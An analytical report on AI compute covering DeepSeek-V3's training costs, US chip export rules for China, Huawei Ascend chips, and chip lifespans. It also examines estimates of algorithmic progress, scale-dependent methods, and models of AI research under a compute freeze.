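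*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. Meta used about 11 times as many chip-hours, and nearly all of the difference comes from the model design. Llama activates 405 billion parameters per token, also about 11 times V3's 37 billion, and both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek got roughly as many useful FLOP from each chip-hour as Meta did, which is an achievement given the slower links and the extra communication in a mixture-of-experts model.

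Every token in such a model has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways:

- It limited each token to experts on at most four servers.
- It sent each token over the slow network between servers once, then passed it on over the faster links inside the server.
- It scheduled computation and communication to overlap, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.
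- It avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, which requires the fastest links.

DeepSeek also did most of the training in 8 bits. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, explains that the company added up intermediate results in 32 bits to preserve precision. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

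The often-quoted cost of about $5.6 million is the number of chip-hours times an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out earlier research and all experiments on model design, algorithms and data. If the final run took a tenth of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the rest would have cost another $50 million at the same rental price. Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

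*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from DeepSeek-V3 that better algorithms could still raise capabilities if growth in compute suddenly stopped. V3 supports this, but it is weak evidence about slow chips, because the H800s it was trained on are as fast at arithmetic as H100s. DeepSeek overcame a small budget and slow links between chips. DeepSeek would have needed almost seven times as many H20s to do the same arithmetic in the same time.

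### Which chips the export rules allow

US export rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per operation. An H20 has a TPP of about 2,400 and an H200 about 15,800. The rules have changed often. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the government tightened them in 2023 to cover chips Nvidia had modified for China, then required a license for the H20 in 2025 and approved sales that August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

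In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the H200 eligible for case-by-case review for export to China. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its US sales, and a US laboratory must test the chips. Applications for faster chips, including all of Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips, still face a presumption of denial.

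Few of the permitted chips reached China. The US government approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026), but in July a US official told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, and each had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

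Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended in October, but its interim chief executive said in November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China had already been refusing most deliveries, and a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) thinks Beijing would rather build demand for domestic chips.

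A rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek-V3's cluster had almost three times that much. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The law firm's list of changes does not mention the January policy, so H200 licenses still seem possible in principle, but as of December 2026 Chinese developers mostly have to work with domestic chips and the Nvidia chips they already hold.

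### What Chinese developers run on domestic chips

Serving came first. Xu says Huawei's engineers worked from January to April 2025 so that its Ascend 910B and 910C chips could meet demand for DeepSeek's models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that a 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek's own H800s averaged 1,850 each. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, because its figure comes from a benchmark and DeepSeek's from ordinary service.

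Training on Huawei's Ascend chips has been harder than inference. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on them, with Huawei engineers on site, but never completed a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow connections between chips and immature software.

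Other attempts to train models on Huawei's Ascend chips have worked. In 2025, Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them. The training run reached 30 percent utilization, compared with about 40 percent for Meta's largest Llama 3 model on H100s. In January 2026, Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator it said was trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Large training runs on Ascend chips are therefore possible, but the clearest success is Huawei's own, and Huawei makes the chips and writes their software.

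There is less evidence that the best Chinese models of 2026 depended on domestic chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading one shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers abroad. It names no study, so this is weak evidence for such a broad claim. If the claim is true, these models are poor examples of what a developer can do without good hardware.

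Supply is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output that year will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would still be more than 400 times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, so China's shortage is severe mainly in comparison with the United States. Huawei's chips will probably deliver less computing power in practice than these figures suggest, because its software is less mature.

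### Reinforcement learning on distant and mixed chips

In ordinary pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model, the chips have to exchange about 140 gigabytes of parameter changes every few seconds. A single exchange would take almost 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The slowest chip also holds up all the others, so adding old chips to a run can make it slower.

Generating rollouts needs no such exchange. Each chip, or small group of chips, runs its own copy of the model on its own problems and sends back only text. A batch of 4,096 rollouts with 10,000 tokens each takes up about 160 megabytes, which the same connection could carry in under two seconds. A slow chip simply returns fewer rollouts. After an update, the new parameters have to be sent to the generating chips, but these can keep working with the old parameters until the new ones arrive.

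The startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rollouts from a changing pool of volunteers' chips around the world (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Each round used 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems. Sending the new parameters, about 62 gigabytes, to the volunteers took around 14 minutes. In smaller tests, rollouts from parameters up to four updates old worked as well as fresh ones. Because volunteers could cheat or make mistakes, software checked that each rollout came from the right model.

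The run showed that the method works, but the model hardly improved. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent, while its score on an instruction-following test fell by about two points. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, so there may have been little left to gain on those problems. The updates still ran on a central group of well-connected chips.

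A developer with a mixed stock of chips can use H100s and H200s in one building for the updates, and H20s and A100s elsewhere to generate the rollouts. But a copy of the model has to fit on each group of generating chips, which gets difficult for old chips as models grow. Different chips also round numbers differently, which adds to the mismatch between generation and training that Khatri and colleagues had to correct. Pretraining can be spread out too, if each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their changes, but developers have shown this only for models much smaller than the leading ones.

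### How long old chips last

A chip can stop being useful because it breaks, because it uses too much power, or because newer software no longer runs on it.

The best public figures on breakdowns come from Meta's largest Llama 3 run. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faulty chip memory another 72. If all 220 of those faults had destroyed a chip, the annual failure rate would be about 9 percent. The true rate of permanent failure must be lower, since a restart or repair fixes many faults. But these chips were new, and failures may become more common as they wear out.

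Even if 9 percent of chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, developers could maintain their output by improving efficiency about 10 percent a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated far larger gains, of 3.5-fold a year, so breakdowns would matter much only if algorithmic progress nearly stopped. Owners could also limit losses by repairing broken servers with parts from others and running chips at lower power.

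The world's stock of AI chips is also young. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's 2026 output exceeds all the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If customers install most of those chips, more than half of the computing power available in a freeze that began now would be about a year old or less.

Companies write off AI servers over about five or six years. Meta uses five and a half, and Amazon shortened its period for some servers from six years to five in 2025. These periods partly reflect how soon better chips make old ones unprofitable, so they don't reliably indicate how long a chip can physically work. A Google executive said in November 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use.

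Power matters mainly because new chips could use it instead. An A100 draws about 400 watts and an H200 up to 700, so the A100 uses 1.8 times as much energy per arithmetic operation. For reading memory, which is most of the work in decode, it uses about 1.4 times as much. If the rest of the server and the cooling double the A100's consumption, its electricity costs about $560 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting it out at $1 an hour would bring in almost $9,000. An owner would still normally retire it once a site ran out of power, because a newer chip could do more with the same supply. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Without new chips, owners would no longer have that reason to retire old ones.

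Older chips can also lose software support. In 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100, a chip it introduced in 2017, from new versions of its programming tools. Owners can keep using the old versions, but new kernels and model designs may not run on them. Nvidia would have more reason to support old chips if it had no new ones to sell.

As chips age and become less reliable, they also suit serving models and generating rollouts better than large training runs. One failure in a training run can stop thousands of chips until the software restarts from the last saved copy of the model. A failure during serving or rollout generation interrupts only the requests on the affected server, so developers could keep using unreliable chips for this work long after taking them out of large training runs.

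## Whether algorithmic gains depend on growing compute

Earlier sections often used an estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. Training runs also grew quickly during the period the estimate covers, so part of the gain may have come from using good methods in larger runs. On fixed hardware, that part of the gain would soon run out, but gains from new ideas could continue.

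### Measuring algorithmic progress

The usual measure compares how much computation an old and a new method need for the same result:

compute-equivalent gain = FLOP with the old method / FLOP with the new method

If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is threefold. Training old and new methods side by side at large scale is usually too expensive, so most estimates come from published models of different ages and sizes.

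The standard figure for several years came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on older language benchmarks. Their formula predicts a model's loss from its parameters N and training tokens D, but lets both count for more with each year t:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given loss every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3), a reduction of a little under threefold a year. Extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total reduction of about 22,000-fold. They were cautious about this number because their data contained no direct example of a gain even half that large and because some methods help more in larger runs.

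The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the fit can't easily separate the two advantages. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, accepts this criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill and says true growth could be as much as nine times slower than an estimate of this kind.

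### Why current estimates differ

Newer estimates range from less than twofold a year to the 60-fold in the title of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*:

| Source | Yearly gain | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 | Small controlled training runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | About 3 | Cost of using a model, not of training it |
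| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6, 10 or 20, depending on the statistical method | Training compute and capability scores |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) | Least training compute to reach each capability level |

The controlled runs give the most precise estimates, but they leave out post-training, synthetic data and anything that only helps in large runs. The highest estimates include more sources of progress but rest on very few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models implies a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

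Distillation also raises the estimates. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If researchers count only the student's compute, this looks like a 30-fold gain, although nobody could have trained the student without the teacher. This problem is especially likely to affect estimates of how little compute later models need to match earlier ones.

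Most estimates also miss some gains from post-training, and these gains could be large. A study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use.

Anson Ho guesses that algorithmic efficiency, including gains from post-training, grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. He finds this hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. He thinks better data and improvements whose benefits grow with scale each explain part of the discrepancy.

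### A method that works better in larger runs

A scale-dependent improvement has a compute-equivalent gain that rises with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate this. A new method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. If the gain grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, that factor is about 1.3:

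| Training run with the new method | FLOP the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.8 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 |

Suppose researchers discover the method when the largest runs take 10²² FLOP. Over the next five years, developers increase their runs to 10²⁵ FLOP but find no other algorithmic improvements. Someone who compares the latest model with the old method will measure a fourfold gain. The new method provided a 1.8-fold gain when it was discovered, and the larger runs contributed the other factor of 2.2. Over the five years, that 2.2-fold gain would look like algorithmic progress of 17 percent a year.

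This also leads to double counting. A forecaster who multiplies the growth in training compute by the measured algorithmic gain, as in the definition of effective compute, may then assume that the algorithmic gain would continue even if compute stopped growing. In this example, the gain would have stopped at 1.8.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The largest known case is the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, which began in 2017. A recurrent network, of which the LSTM was the leading kind, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer uses attention instead, so it can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

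Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to find which innovations added up to the factor of 22,000. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one improvement at a time, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most of the gains were small:

- A newer activation function (SwiGLU) gave 1.17-fold.
- Rotary encoding, a way to represent the positions of tokens, gave 1.44-fold.
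- Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how strongly each update changes the model, gave less than 1.05-fold.
- Moving normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, to before the attention step gave 1.87-fold. A newer type of normalization gave only 1.09-fold.

The gains also overlapped. Based on tests of each improvement separately, reversing four together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T. Separate tests therefore overstate what each improvement contributed. Even including published estimates for innovations they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of less than a factor of 100.

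They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each, with C as the training compute in FLOP:

- transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The transformer's loss falls faster with compute, so its advantage keeps growing. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain ≈ (C / (9 × 10¹²))^0.39

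where C is the transformer's compute. The gain is about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 90 at 10¹⁸ and about 10,000 at 2 × 10²³, and it grows roughly 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between parameters and data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow about equally. The two rules perform similarly at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 2 × 10²³ FLOP the newer one is nearly ten times as efficient.

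Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 21,400-fold over LSTMs at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they treat as the compute frontier of 2025. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, these two changes account for 91 percent of the total. The other changes they counted contribute a combined factor of about 2.5, or 12 percent a year if spread over the eight years from 2017.

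The estimate extrapolates more than a million-fold from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, and the developer with a million H100s could do the same computation in under a second. The estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in the fitted curves. For the 2023 frontier, the paper gives a total of 6,930 in one place and 3,360 in another. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent moves the lower figure to anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000.

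The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly worked on scaling LSTMs. Switching off dropout, a standard LSTM setting, lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so better tuning might narrow the gap further. The "2025 frontier" of 2 × 10²³ FLOP follows the trend for notable models in general, and LLaMA 3-70B took about 30 times as much compute to train.

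Experiments on small models, at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, showed without extrapolation that the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 6 to 8, not thousands. A developer limited to small training runs therefore gained far less from a decade of published methods than the leading companies did. Such a developer can still benefit from better data and from distilling larger models, which the experiments did not cover.

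Other evidence also suggests that model design has improved slowly apart from these two changes. The controlled runs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* showed an improvement of 24 percent a year at 10¹⁹ FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess of about 30 percent a year since 2018 and argues that the eight-month halving time mostly reflects developers running transformers at ever larger scale.

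### Mixture-of-experts

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain, because such models are hard to test at very small sizes. Twofold now looks too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites estimates of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP from one study and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP from another. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the larger estimate is for the smaller amount of compute, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

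The gain from a mixture-of-experts design could plausibly grow with scale, because the model has to learn which experts should handle each token, and each expert trains on only some of the text. In a small run, the experts have little capacity and see little text, so they may not specialize enough to make up for the extra complexity. If the gain does grow with scale, the 91 percent figure understates how much past progress depended on larger runs.

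Researchers had the basic idea for mixture-of-experts models in the early 1990s and applied it to language models in 2017, but the largest benefits came later, once developers had enough chips to hold and train many experts.

### Tests on two small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* examines whether language models would keep improving if computing power stopped growing. Using gains calculated from the original papers, it classifies layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as advances that help at every scale, and the transformer (20- to 50-fold), mixture-of-experts (7- to 11-fold), sparse attention (about 5- to 7-fold) and multi-query attention as advances that help mainly at high compute. Multi-query attention makes models much faster to serve but hardly changes how much training they need.

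The team then tested five of the seven on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient:

| Method | Expected to need high compute? | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1.06 | 1.00 |
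| Layer normalization | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three combined | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The paper concludes that progress could continue even if compute stopped growing, because some methods help at every scale. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, little of the gain would remain at the scale of leading models, so the label "compute-independent" doesn't fit these results very well.

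The evidence for the high-compute group is also weak. Sparse and multi-query attention improved with size, but neither did better than the baseline, so the tests don't show that they would help in large models. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's own definition should mean a gain above 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. The team lacked the resources to test mixture-of-experts, and it stopped every run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run. The study's main contribution is the distinction between the two groups, but its two model sizes are too close together to show which methods belong in which.

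Josephson (2025) is more pessimistic in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article by one of the team. He estimates that methods requiring high compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain, and thinks that AI systems doing AI research would need to find more such methods to make very fast progress.

### Low compute in the past, high compute today

The experiments described so far mostly test whether past progress was possible at low compute, which is a different question from whether progress would slow if compute stayed at today's very high level.

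Forethought uses estimates by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate what would have happened if every training run since 2017 had used 10¹⁸ FLOP. The methods of 2025 would then have been 155 times as efficient as LSTMs, rather than 21,400 times. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when runs were growing, and most of the 155-fold gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

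Reasoning models would probably also have been impossible if compute had not grown, because reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds at the task. Epoch AI thinks this training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. So a large part of past progress seems to have needed growing compute.

A freeze at today's level would be different, because developers would keep every method that already works at that scale and could immediately get the full gain that new methods offer there. In Davidson's example, researchers who discover the method when runs take 10²⁵ FLOP get a fourfold gain at once, while those who discover it at 10²⁰ get a factor of only 1.1. Developers would lose the further gains that come from growing compute, along with any methods that only start to help in runs larger than they can manage. A developer with a million chips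 could still move from runs of 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁷ by concentrating its chips, which in this example would add another factor of 1.3.

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could make progress during a freeze slower or faster than past trends suggest. It could be slower because past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline figures. It could be faster because each level of compute may make new methods worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to explore those that work at today's scale. Measurements from tiny models support the prediction of slower progress, while the case for faster progress is mostly an argument that those measurements may not apply.

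Josephson and Davidson have disagreed about whether researchers need frontier-scale runs to find the best methods. Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few developers could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than earlier researchers had. This explains why compute mattered in the past, but a freeze at today's level would not stop such experiments, since those companies would still have their H100s.

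OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year. Both models are transformers, so the switch to that architecture can't explain the difference, though better data and distillation might.

Anson Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his article even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely reason than scale-dependent methods. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, fit the same pattern. But in all these cases, developers had growing amounts of compute for experiments.

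### Comparing one model with the next

Davidson agrees that scale-dependence inflates measured progress, but argues that the effect is small if companies measure progress the way he thinks they do. He is asking whether the loop of AI improving AI could speed up on constant hardware. That depends on how much efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort, so overestimating the improvement makes a speed-up look more likely than it is.

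He describes a company that trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model, using newer algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The natural way to measure progress is to ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the algorithmic gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3-fold. He guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

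The correction is to train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute of the 2025 model, and estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match this smaller model. In his example they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. Efficiency then doubles about every nine months instead of every seven.

The bias is small here because compute only triples between the two models. In the earlier example, compute grew a thousandfold after the discovery, which multiplied the measured gain by 2.2. Tripling compute would multiply the gain by only 1.13. Even the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the known case that depends most on scale, grows by a factor of about 1.5 when compute triples.

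Changing the reference each year also stops old discoveries from counting again. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without any new ideas. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but if the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant factor of two, they don't improve at all relative to ordinary transformers. Comparing each model with its predecessor would correctly show no progress.

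Davidson's argument is convincing about that kind of measurement, but it doesn't support estimates that compare models across a decade, such as Ho and colleagues' estimate. It also depends on a guess about what companies do, and he stresses that all his numbers are made up. If the new algorithms helped mainly in larger runs, the 2025 algorithms might need only 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the smaller 2026 model. The corrected gain would then be 1.2 instead of 3.3, and most of the apparent progress would have come from the larger run.

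He therefore wants AI companies to publish, for each new generation, how the new algorithms perform at the previous generation's compute and how the old algorithms' performance grows with compute. In his example, the extra training run would take a third as much compute as the 2026 model. Runs at several smaller sizes would use even less compute and would show whether the gain rises with scale, but they might miss methods that start to help only near the frontier.

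## Research with a fixed number of chips

During a freeze, developers could still adopt new methods that work at today's scale, but finding those methods takes chips. Nobody can reliably predict how a change to a model's design or training data will turn out, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas with 10²² FLOP each, the best 100 with 10²³ each and the best ten with 10²⁵ each. The tests take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, about 19 times as much as training LLaMA 3-70B, and the last ten account for more than 80 percent of it.

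A company that skips the large tests can miss good ideas. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed of little use. It became important only as models grew.

Leading companies have been able to afford more and larger experiments every year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A freeze would end that growth and probably slow the search for better methods. How much depends on whether researchers, human or AI, can make up for the missing experiments.

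### Experiments as the only input

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of what happens when compute grows more slowly. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks (in the time a skilled person would need) that AI agents complete half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

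- Y is the time horizon.
- C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute.
- F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.
- E is experiment compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- λ measures how much extra experiments help. With λ = 1, twice the experiment compute doubles the speed of improvement.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With constant experiment compute, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

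If experiment compute grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

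This result requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same methods. Their fit gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but used the same slope for all of them. Training compute then explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 94.9 percent after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The horizon leveled off slightly at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

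The check also supports only the first equation. Models that share the same methods can't show how experiments lead to better methods. The historical record doesn't settle this either, because compute and research staff both grew quickly over the same years.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI agents reach a time horizon of one month with a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. With an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

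Neither equation includes research labor. Whitfill and colleagues find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, but they acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out from the start that AI researchers could speed up progress on constant hardware.

### The first years of a freeze

The proportional rule seems to imply that algorithmic progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. But the rule describes the long run, and the second equation shows how progress would slow down on the way there. With E constant, it becomes

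dA/dt = k × A^(1−β)

for some constant k. This means that A^β rises by the same amount, βk, every year. Solving for A gives

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where A₀ is algorithmic efficiency when the freeze begins, g is its growth rate at that moment, and t is the number of years since then.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year and experiment compute quadrupling. The continuous growth rates are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so λ/β is 1.10/1.39 ≈ 0.79. If λ is 1, β is about 1.26. After one year of the freeze, algorithms are (1 + 1.39)^0.79 ≈ 2.0 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 3 times on the earlier trend. After three years they are 3.7 times as efficient, compared with 27 times.

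Other values of β fit the same growth rates if λ changes with it:

| β | λ | Gain after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 42 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 1.26 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Earlier trend | – | 3 | 27 | 59,000 |

The last value of β is hard to believe, because λ = 1.58 means that doubling the number of experiments would triple the speed of research. Some of the extra experiments would surely duplicate others or test worse ideas, so λ is probably below 1 and the upper rows are more realistic. The rows look similar in the first year, and the differences become large only later.

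Training compute would also stop growing, which makes the total slowdown much larger. Before the freeze, effective compute grew 3 × 4 = 12-fold a year in this illustration. The 3.7-fold gain over three years on frozen hardware equals about six months of growth at the earlier rate, so a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would not quite double in those three years.

Developers could reduce the slowdown by giving research a larger share of their chips. With β = 1.26, doubling experiment compute on the first day would raise the three-year gain from 3.7 to 5.9. But if part of the threefold yearly gain came from using good methods in increasingly large runs, the starting rate g is too high and all these figures are too optimistic.

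### How well labor can replace compute

The illustration leaves out researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace experiment compute in the second equation with a mixture of compute and labor L:

research effort = E^(1−α) × L^α

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Each input makes the other more useful, but enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. With α = 0.5, 100 times as much labor makes research ten times as fast, even if compute stays the same.

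With Tadepalli's exponents (0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute), growth in labor could keep algorithmic progress from fading out. If research staff had been doubling every year before the freeze and kept doubling, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. No company could keep doubling its human staff for long, but it might be able to keep doubling its number of AI researchers.

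The more general CES form (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows for a hard limit:

research speed = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how easily labor can replace compute. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, research speed can't rise above a ceiling, however much labor a company adds. With a = 0.5 and constant compute, the formula gives these speeds relative to the start:

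| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that limited compute would soon stop AI from speeding up its own development. It cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. At that value, even unlimited AI labor would make research less than six times as fast. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this argument one of the strongest objections to the idea but doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research.

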